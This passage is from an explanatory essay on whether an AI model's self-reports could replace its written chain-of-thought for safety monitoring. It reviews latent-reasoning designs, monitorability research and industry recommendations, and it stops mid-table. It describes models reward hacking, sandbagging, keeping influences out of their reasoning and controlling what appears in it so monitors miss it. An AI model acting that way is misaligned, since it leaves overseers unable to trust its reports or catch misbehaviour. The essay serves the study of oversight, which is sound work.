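# How much evidence would justify replacing an AI model's written reasoning with its own reports of hidden reasoning

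## Written reasoning, hidden reasoning and self-reports

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes what is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats the process on the longer text. Since about 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate steps before they answer a question or take an action. These steps are the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought.

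Developers wanted written reasoning because it makes models better at hard problems. It also proved useful for safety, because a monitor (a person or another AI system) can read it for signs that a model is about to deceive someone or break a rule. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says that OpenAI credited such monitoring with catching misbehaviour during the training of a new model.

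Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. This is called latent reasoning, and it leaves a monitor with less text or none. One proposed substitute is to ask the model what it was thinking and treat its answer as evidence. How much evidence a developer should have before relying on these reports instead depends partly on what written reasoning provides, which depends on how the models compute.

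### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. The most advanced models probably have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. A token enters at the bottom of the stack as a list of numbers. Each layer revises the list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. At the top, the model converts the final list (the last hidden state) into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass.

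A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Information can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but not back down. If the top layer produces a result that needs more work, the model can return it to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token and reading it back in. Although a transformer does much of its work in parallel, steps that depend on earlier results have to run in sequence. A calculation with more of these steps than the layers can perform has to go through the text.

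This is the serial-depth argument, which Korbak and colleagues put forward in a 2025 position paper. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made it quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, then look for the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable point. Summing *n* numbers adds log₂ *n* operations to the chain, because pairs can be added in parallel. For a transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the chain's length grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*).

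Text length barely matters in this formula. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the formula gives an upper bound of 11,662 operations at the longest text the model accepts, and text length accounts for only 340 of those. The bound holds however much reasoning the model writes, because each token it writes breaks the chain of operations.

Complexity theory supports the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without writing intermediate steps, a transformer with constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If it writes *T* steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that intermediate steps add little power if their number grows only logarithmically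 with the size of the problem, and more if it grows linearly.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't determine when a particular commercial model has to start writing. The serial-depth argument also doesn't rule out harmful plans that take only a few steps to form, since these could fit inside one forward pass. And it depends on the tokens meaning what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for models that learned mostly from human writing, but weaker the more a developer trains the reasoning purely for getting answers right.

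### Feeding the hidden state back

There are two main ways around the bottleneck. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) took the more direct one in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with a method they named Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". In its latent mode, the model feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. A hidden state can keep several candidate next steps open at once, whereas a token records a single choice from the vocabulary.

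The model learns this gradually, starting with problems that have all their steps written out. Each later stage replaces one more written step, beginning with the first, with one or two hidden states, until no written steps remain. Training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text, and nothing requires a hidden state to encode the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small, old model. On GSM8k, a set of school-level maths problems, Coconut got 34.1% right while generating about 8 tokens per problem. Written reasoning got 42.9% with 25 tokens, and answering with no reasoning got 16.5%. The hidden steps therefore recovered two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning with about a third of the tokens. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching a web of relations, Coconut beat written reasoning 97.0% to 77.5%.

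Most of the gain on ProsQA seems to come from the gradual training schedule. When the researchers kept that schedule but replaced the fed-back hidden states with blank "pause" tokens, the model still scored 96.6%. On GSM8k, the same swap cut accuracy to 24.1%, which is better evidence that the hidden states contribute to the model's accuracy.

Coconut also relied on written reasoning during training. Without the gradual schedule, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, no better than a model that doesn't reason. In later work, *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained hidden steps from final answers alone by moving from easy problems to harder ones, and matched or beat methods that had intermediate steps to learn from. Their tasks were small (parity, reachability in graphs, multi-digit addition). Still, the hidden steps in a model trained this way don't replace human-written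 ones, so there are no original steps to compare them with.

Coconut greatly increases depth on this measure. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculate its depth by multiplying the depth of one forward pass by the number of latent steps. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B that took 100 latent steps would have an unreadable chain of more than a million operations. Among open models with ordinary written reasoning, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

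### Looping the layers

The other route, called recurrent depth, keeps the tokens and does more computation before each one. A model built this way is a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and eight layers. Two layers take in the text, four run in a loop, and two produce the next token. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run.

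The finished model solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop. With 32 loops, it solved 34.8% under strict marking and 42.1% under lenient marking. The model also wrote out its steps in this test, so the result doesn't show that loops can replace written reasoning. Early in training, Geiping and colleagues compared the looped model with a twin that had the same layers but ran them once. The looped model scored about 9% and the twin about 2%. Easier tasks gained less from long looping. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the score had nearly stopped improving by eight loops.

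Looping improves accuracy for a given model size, but it doesn't make each token faster. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers, which multiplies the delay, and that standard implementations also need more memory with each loop. Any saving comes from needing fewer tokens. Coconut's hidden steps, by contrast, take up places in the sequence as tokens do, and *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) puts the two approaches in separate families on this basis.

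The two routes also differ in how much reasoning they hide. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. Its effective depth is eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model, and it still has to write a token at the end. A looped model is therefore close to a somewhat deeper standard model if it has few loops, but not if it has hundreds.

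That limit holds only if nothing but the token carries a late result back to the start of the model's computation. Geiping and colleagues showed that their model could begin each new token's loop from the previous token's final hidden state, without further training. A chain of hidden reasoning can then continue from one token to the next without passing through the text. A developer could turn this on in a looped model whose output looked ordinary.

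In published work, Coconut is still a research method. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. But recurrent depth is already used in products. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, describes two looped models released within days of each other in November 2026, GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, and its developer advertises that it reaches the right answer "with fewer tokens". According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses recurrent depth.

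### One sum, with less and less of it in view

Suppose a school buys 23 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 100 pencils away and divides the rest equally among 8 classes. Working out how many each class gets takes three steps. The last column below shows what happens if the model adds the 100 when it should subtract it.

| How the model reasons | What a reader sees if the model is right | What a reader sees if it adds the 100 |
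|---|---|---|
| All steps in text | 23 × 12 = 276; 276 − 100 = 176; 176 ÷ 8 = 22. Answer: 22 | 23 × 12 = 276; 276 + 100 = 376; 376 ÷ 8 = 47. Answer: 47 |
| First step hidden | 276 − 100 = 176; 176 ÷ 8 = 22. Answer: 22 | 276 + 100 = 376; 376 ÷ 8 = 47. Answer: 47 |
| All steps hidden | Answer: 22 | Answer: 47 |

The reader loses little here when one step is hidden, because the number 276 still appears and anyone can work out where it came from. If the mistake were in the hidden step, though, the reader would see a wrong number with no sign of how it arose. With every step hidden, the reader has to redo the sum to learn that 47 is wrong, and even then can't tell what went wrong. A sum about pencils is easy to redo, but several days of programming isn't, and a monitor most needs the intermediate steps for that kind of work.

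A Coconut model marks where its hidden reasoning starts and stops, so the reader at least knows that some took place. A looped model gives its answer with no such markers in the text.

Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing reasoning. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first hidden state into words, they often got intermediate values from the calculation. This measurement is made from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly or accurately.

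### What a self-report is

A self-report is a model's statement of what it was computing, intending or taking into account. If asked how it got its answer, the model that answered 22 might write, "I multiplied 23 by 12, took away 100 and divided by 8."

That self-report has the same content as the written steps in the first row of the table, but it comes after the answer, so someone could change every number in it and the answer would still be 22. When a model reasons in text, it computes later lines from earlier ones. If someone changed 176 to 184 before the model read it back, a model that was using its text should answer 23. Written reasoning has its own weaknesses. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can write one line of reasoning while using another, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that a readable step is only a snapshot of part of the computation. But on a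 problem too long for one forward pass, an ordinary transformer has to put some of its working into the text to reach the answer. A self-report doesn't have to depend on the calculation it describes. The model may be able to draw on traces of its earlier hidden states when it writes the report, but it could also put together a plausible account from the question and the answer, as a person who never saw the working could.

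### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A developer might keep the written reasoning and add self-reports as an extra source for the monitor. Even an unreliable report could then be worth having, if it sometimes points to a problem that the written reasoning didn't show. The main danger is that a reassuring report makes people read the written reasoning less carefully.

In the second row of the table, the developer instead accepts less written reasoning by adopting a design that moves some steps out of the text. This can happen without anyone deciding to drop a safeguard, because the developer may choose the design to save money by using fewer tokens. The developer then uses self-reports to argue that the loss is tolerable, but this argument works only if the reports cover the steps that disappeared.

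If a monitor relies on self-reports alone, they are the only description it gets of the model's reasoning. The monitor can still watch what the model does, but if a report leaves out a bad intention, the monitor has no other text in which to find it before the model acts.

Showing that self-reports are a useful addition to what monitors have now does not show that they can replace any of it. The discussion below concerns two decisions that would take some of it away, accepting less written reasoning and relying on self-reports alone.

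## What the 2025 cross-laboratory paper asks of developers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper published in July 2025, contains advice for developers thinking of giving up written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and 39 co-authors wrote the paper and revised it that December. They include staff of competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as academics, government researchers and people from safety nonprofits. Among the endorsers are Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The authors and endorsers all signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers.

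Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cause harm, from what it can observe. Korbak and colleagues expect a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does, and they recommend using it alongside those methods. They also think developers could easily lose monitorability, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

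### Necessity and propensity

The paper gives two reasons to expect written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. One is necessity, which is the serial-depth argument again. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak compares the text to working memory and says the argument applies only when the task is hard enough that the model would fail without the text, and only when the model is a transformer.

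The other reason is propensity, a model's tendency to reason in text even when it could do without. The evidence for this is experimental. Korbak says that when researchers tell a model to keep a piece of information out of its reasoning, it often can't.

Only a model's need to reason in text could support a strong safety claim, because that need limits what the model is able to do. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model's layers can hold, the model has to write out part of the plan even if it is trying to hide it, though it might disguise the wording. A tendency to reason in text could weaken with further training or a different prompt, and a developer would have to measure it again in every new model. This tendency may already be weakening. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can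 control what appears in its reasoning substantially better than two earlier models could.

A model with latent reasoning no longer needs to write out its reasoning, though it still tends to. Korbak et al. list four ways written reasoning could stop being useful to a monitor, and call a move away from transformers "probably most worrying". The other three come from training. Long training can make the text drift away from ordinary English, and developers can distort it by rewarding reasoning that looks nice, either directly or by accident. A developer could in principle avoid these problems by training the same design differently, but careful training can't make a model need written reasoning if its design doesn't require it.

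A model doesn't need to report on its hidden reasoning to complete a task, so trust in a self-report depends on the model being able to report truthfully and tending to do so. A developer who replaces written reasoning with self-reports therefore loses the argument that the model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and relies instead on measurements of how it usually behaves.

### How far the necessity argument reaches

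A model's need to reason in writing may be a weaker ground for relying on that reasoning than it seems. Researchers have known for some time that models leave out of their reasoning things that influenced their answers, such as a hint in the question. Korbak replies in his talk that these experiments use questions the model could have answered without reasoning, so the text rationalises an answer it already had. He thinks people sometimes overstate the case against written reasoning because of these experiments.

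Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that reply in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave medical records to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning. Then they deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without it, over up to 2,000 attempts each way. If the model was right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, they counted the fact as having influenced at least a fifth of the right answers, since (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.2.

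By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the model's answer only after the model had finished reasoning. They inserted the missing fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer, which produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning itself, possibly by slightly biasing many steps.

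Bürger and colleagues separate four levels of necessity. They expect written reasoning to reveal behaviour at the highest level, where the model needs many consecutive steps devoted to the behaviour itself. This is still a hypothesis, and they tested harmless tasks on models with at most 31 billion parameters. But the distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what it would lose by replacing written reasoning. The safety claim depends on whether the misbehaviour needs written reasoning, not just on whether the model's work does. A long plan to sabotage a project might need it, while a slight bias towards the developer's own products might not.

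### The three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) and use the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. In his talk, Korbak says that measuring and using monitorability scores has no significant downside, whereas most other policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs.

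Developers have partly taken up the first two requests. OpenAI has released data and code from its evaluations and has added results to the system cards of models going back to o3. It promises to keep reporting "as long as" monitorability remains an important layer of its safety strategy. Under that condition, it could stop reporting once it decided to rely on something else, which is when outsiders would most want the results.

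Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators. All three companies fully report how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning, compared with watching the model's actions alone. They report only part of what the other four call for:

- outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text
- whether the text matches the computation behind it
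- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor

The companies also use different tests, so their scores are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman point out that publishing a bad score doesn't oblige a developer to act on it.

Korbak and colleagues' third recommendation is that developers act on the scores. In one of their examples, 3(a), a developer whose architecture lacks monitorable reasoning should consider whether to proceed with it and should document the decision.

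Suppose a developer has a new design that cuts the cost of each answer by a third. A monitor reading the current model's reasoning catches 90 out of 100 planted cases of sabotage, but with the new design it catches 70. If the developer discussed this, decided that the saving was worth it and wrote down why, that would satisfy example 3(a). Dropping the design on the same figures would satisfy it too. The developer might also write that it will ask the model for self-reports to make up the difference, but the example has no standard for judging whether self-reports would make up for the 20 missed cases.

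A written record is still useful because someone at the company has to notice that it is giving up a safeguard, and a later investigator can check the record. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, asks for more in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which Ryan Greenblatt, one of the 2025 authors, co-wrote. Companies would publish a policy listing the designs they think could reduce monitorability and the evidence that would rule that out, and third parties would review the evidence about every six months. A company that publishes its standard first can't choose one to fit a design it already wants to use.

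### What the paper leaves open

Korbak and colleagues set no threshold for monitorability, saying it's unclear what level would be enough. They also say that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it prevents harm. A monitor that flags nine in ten harmful attempts does little good if the model acts within seconds and nobody reads the flags until morning. A much weaker monitor could still be useful against a model that keeps trying. If it catches 30% of attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Whether that helps depends on how much damage the earlier attempts did and what the developer does after the first catch.

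Korbak and colleagues also don't name anyone outside the company to judge the evidence. People who signed the same paper can interpret a result differently. Gizmodo reported that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to its architecture.

The recommendations don't mention self-reports as a replacement for written reasoning, and the paper's reference list contains no study devoted to whether models can describe their own processing. Developers and critics therefore can't claim that the 41 authors either approved or rejected such a replacement. The authors were writing about how to keep a safeguard and had little reason to assess this alternative. Their first recommendation suggests a way to assess it. After measuring how well a monitor does with written reasoning, a developer can give the same monitor self-reports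 on the same cases and compare the results.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that a firm commitment to keeping written reasoning in its current form could rule out safety methods that work better. They have in mind process supervision, in which a developer rewards or penalises the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. They think some forms of it could plausibly make models substantially safer, though they are far from sure. But training on the reasoning can also teach a model to hide things in it.

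This caveat is about giving up some monitorability for more safety. It would cover self-reports only if a developer had evidence that self-reports made a model safer than written reasoning does. Saving money on tokens wouldn't meet that condition.

### The industry's version

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published similar advice with a clearer default. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps. They should do so until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal states from outside, provide similar insight. The Forum thinks these methods don't yet, and for now it counts the harm to monitoring as a "significant con" of latent reasoning.

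Unlike example 3(a), this gives developers a standard to meet. A replacement has to provide about as much insight as written reasoning did. The Forum doesn't say how to measure insight, and it names interpretability as the possible replacement without mentioning self-reports. Self-reports, unlike interpretability, rely on the model to describe itself correctly, so a developer who wanted to apply the Forum's standard to them would first have to show that they reflect what the model actually computed.

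The phrase "all else equal" weakens the preference considerably. Developers adopt latent reasoning because they expect it to make a model cheaper or more capable, so all else usually isn't equal. In the Forum's example, a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would have made the reasoning much harder to read. That is an easy case, and the Forum gives no guidance on large gains. It also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

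The Forum does not recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because it fears that public attention would push them to tidy up the text. That worry is reasonable, but without publication the public cannot check a company's claim that a new design has reduced monitorability only slightly. Davies and Bearman propose a compromise in which selected outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies, would see the raw text and the relevant details of the architecture.

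### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is likely with a method as new as self-reports. Under example 3(a), a developer that can't tell whether self-reports make up for lost reasoning may go ahead if it records the decision. Anyone who objects then has to show that the loss is dangerous, probably without access to the model. Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the same uncertainty is a reason to keep written reasoning, and the developer needs another consideration that outweighs it. But the developer judges whether it does, so in practice the burden is easy to meet.

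Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, have since asked for a heavier burden of proof: developers should have to demonstrate that any departure from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability, according to Davies and Bearman. Under that rule, developers couldn't make the change if the evidence were inconclusive.

Another proposal appears in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a post on the forum page of Evan Hubinger, who is also one of the 2025 paper's authors. It is aimed at people who doubt that latent reasoning (nicknamed "neuralese") does any harm. The argument is that if the doubters are right, tests of auditing and monitoring should be able to show it. Laboratories would therefore agree to use a model internally only if it couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out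 its abilities. The monitor could use the laboratory's interpretability tools, so the rule wouldn't require written reasoning.

There is a good practical case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the raw reasoning and the test results, and it saves money from the change. Outsiders can't run the comparison without its help. The main objection, raised in the 2025 paper, is that this might block better methods, but a developer with a better method is in the best position to demonstrate it.

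The developer can't prove that a change has left monitoring just as effective. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 test cases with written reasoning and 90 of another 100 with self-reports, the true detection rates could still differ by several percentage points. A developer can show only that any loss is probably smaller than a stated amount, which someone has to choose before the tests begin.

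## How well written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and how often it fails

Choosing sensibly how much detection to give up requires knowing how much written reasoning provides. A monitor given only a model's actions already catches some misbehaviour, so written reasoning should be judged by how much more the monitor catches when given the reasoning too.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Monitors detected models' cheating on programming tasks more effectively when they could read the models' reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs.

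Suppose a monitor catches 50 of 100 cases of sabotage from actions alone and 80 when it also reads the reasoning. If a developer then replaces the reasoning with self-reports and the monitor catches 56, the self-reports have replaced only 6 of the 30 detections that the reasoning added. The new arrangement keeps 70% of the old one's detections, but that figure includes the 50 cases that the monitor would have caught from actions alone.

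### What models leave out

In one experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer, and often it didn't. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test is too strict because it assumes that a model's computation could be written out as a neat series of steps.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a more useful test for safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated a version of the hint experiment that Anthropic had run on its own models. The original hints were very simple, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. A model can process such a hint in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it.

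METR therefore wrote 131 clues, many of them harder. One was a software update note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The problems were maths questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. If it now got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how well the model could work out each clue without writing. If the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

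In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling mistakes.

METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. METR gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so easy that the models could understand them without writing anything out, even though the models often didn't mention those clues.

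A monitor can detect misbehaviour from written reasoning even when the model doesn't admit to it. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a very hard problem but its working never reaches that answer, the gap is evidence of misbehaviour. A self-report might not have such a gap, because the model writes it after it has the answer.

Detection rates may be lower in real use. METR's prompts made the models use the clues reliably and may also have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Its detector also had information about what kind of cheating to look for. In addition, a clue that supplies the whole answer is easier to spot than a slight bias like the ones in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment. METR's figures are therefore better evidence about schemes that a model has to work out step by step than about small influences spread over many steps.

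### OpenAI's tests and how it scores them

OpenAI researchers developed a wider set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its internal state, which they take to include written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring can fail because the information is missing or because the monitor can't interpret it.

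Written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful to a monitor. A model doing long multiplication might not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working. The omissions that matter are those the monitor can't fill in, such as the model's goal.

The paper has three families of tests:

- *Intervention tests* add something to the model's input or surroundings, such as a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the addition influenced the model.
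- *Process tests* use problems that the model has solved correctly. The monitor looks for evidence of a valid route to the answer.
- *Outcome-property tests* use behaviour that researchers can identify independently from what the model did, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. The monitor has to detect it from the reasoning.

The outcome-property tests are the closest to what a safety monitor has to do, but they depend on correct labels. If a model honestly solves a task whose designers thought it impossible, the test labels the solution as cheating and penalises a monitor that correctly doesn't flag it.

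The basic score, g-mean², is the share of misbehaviour cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a researcher's blog post, explains why OpenAI prefers g-mean² to the F1 score, a common alternative that depends partly on how often the model misbehaves.

A monitor might catch 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flag 5% of runs without misbehaviour. If half of all runs involve misbehaviour, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, about 15% are correct, and the F1 score falls sharply although the monitor hasn't changed. Its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in both cases. That makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but a developer can't use it alone to work out how many false alarms its staff would have to check.

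Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. The hint must then have caused at least 60 of the 80, a share of

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75,

where *p*₁ is the rate with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it. No one can tell which 60 runs they were. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of the 80, its observed detection rate is 0.6. OpenAI's researchers divide this by *R*, with a ceiling of 1, which gives 0.8. They then multiply by the square root of the product of two rates: how often the monitor stays silent when the model has the hint but doesn't give the hinted answer, and how often it stays silent when there is no hint. If both rates are 0.9, the final score is 0.72.

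Fu and colleagues proved that the adjusted detection rate is the highest value consistent with the data, so the true rate may be lower. The 0.8 figure assumes that all 48 reports fell among the 60 runs that the hint caused. In the worst case, 20 of the reports fell among the 20 runs that the hint did not cause, and the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. Fu and colleagues say OpenAI researchers independently derived equivalent bounds in October 2026. The highest and lowest possible rates match only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so a careful test would use hints to answers that the model would almost never reach alone.

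The choice of monitor also changes the score considerably. When Fu and colleagues had three monitors read the same reasoning from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a slightly simplified version of OpenAI's score ranged from 60 to 76 out of 100. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* explains in theoretical terms that such differences can arise because a monitor may fail to extract information about the output that the reasoning contains, or may judge it badly. A developer could therefore make self-reports look as good as written reasoning just by giving the self-reports to a stronger monitor.

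Chance can also make monitorability scores misleading. In one of OpenAI's tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later concluded that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring ordinary mistakes. They now run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. They use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the intervention had an effect, and calculate the score from the other 12 of each. If fewer than a tenth of the problems show an effect, they don't report a result.

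### Reasoning length and a model's control over it

Guan and colleagues plot their scores against the length of the reasoning at different effort settings. A model that writes less may give the monitor less evidence. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On a set of hard science questions, its reasoning shrank from an average of 71 sentences to 24, and its rating for completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

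*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, reports that letting a model use longer texts during training may limit gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. The same paper found lower monitorability on harder tasks. A model may need to write more on a hard task, but the text won't necessarily be easy to monitor. A fair comparison of two designs therefore has to match task difficulty and report how much each model wrote.

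A model might also deliberately keep something out of its reasoning. In March 2026, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* that models were bad at this. Their tests, called CoT-Control, pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while thinking about a genetics question. OpenAI, which collaborated on the work, says the tests include more than 13,000 tasks and covered 13 models.

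According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, models' success rate at controlling their reasoning when told to ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models were below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Larger open models had more control than smaller ones. Control fell with longer reasoning, and by more than a factor of ten as models went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

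The same models did much better when the instructions applied to their final output, succeeding between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. A self-report is part of a model's output, so these higher figures probably better indicate how well a model could shape its self-reports. If so, part of the reason for trusting written reasoning in early 2026 wouldn't apply to self-reports.

The researchers treat CoT-Control as a rough substitute for testing whether a model can hide a goal, since it tests simpler things such as avoiding a word on request. They didn't test whether further training could give a model more control. The low scores also describe models from before September 2026. That month, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 60.9% of reasoning texts of around 1,000 tokens, according to its system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

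### Comparing written and latent reasoning

All the results so far come from models that reason in text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared written and latent reasoning directly, using four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. One version reasoned in writing, one answered without reasoning, and two fed hidden states back into the model, much as Coconut does.

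The latent versions differed in their training. CODI learns from a teacher that reasons in writing, but its training doesn't require particular hidden states to match particular written steps. SIM-CoT adds that requirement by training a decoder to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding hidden state.

The researchers added a hint, which was a remark from the user that gave the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed when the hint was removed. They chose correct hints because a monitor could have spotted reliance on a wrong hint from the answer alone. The model would seldom reach that particular wrong answer by itself.

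At first, the hint lowered the latent versions' accuracy on maths problems from about 56% to 30%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every version to use hints. After that, the written version solved 98.6% of the problems when given a hint, CODI solved 94.5% and SIM-CoT solved 93.4%. Their accuracy without hints hardly changed. The researchers saved copies at different stages of training so that they could compare monitors over a range of hint-reliance rates.

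The researchers tried several monitors. A text monitor, a language model trained on labelled examples, read whatever words were available. For the latent versions, these included rough words the researchers had recovered from the hidden states. Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers as the model writes its answer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of hint-reliance than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

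On maths, monitors that read the written reasoning did better than text monitors that saw only the other versions' answers. The words recovered from the hidden states closed most of this gap. Written reasoning helped because, when the model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday multiple-choice questions, written reasoning gave monitors no advantage. The corresponding sign, reasoning that never mentioned the chosen answer, appeared in only 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of others, and it is easy to write plausible support for almost any answer to such questions.

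The probe was the best monitor for most versions and tasks. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their tests on new datasets weaken that conclusion somewhat. The table gives the monitors' AUROC on questions from datasets they hadn't trained on, with the change from their scores on familiar data in brackets.

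| Version of the model | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Everyday questions, text monitor | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
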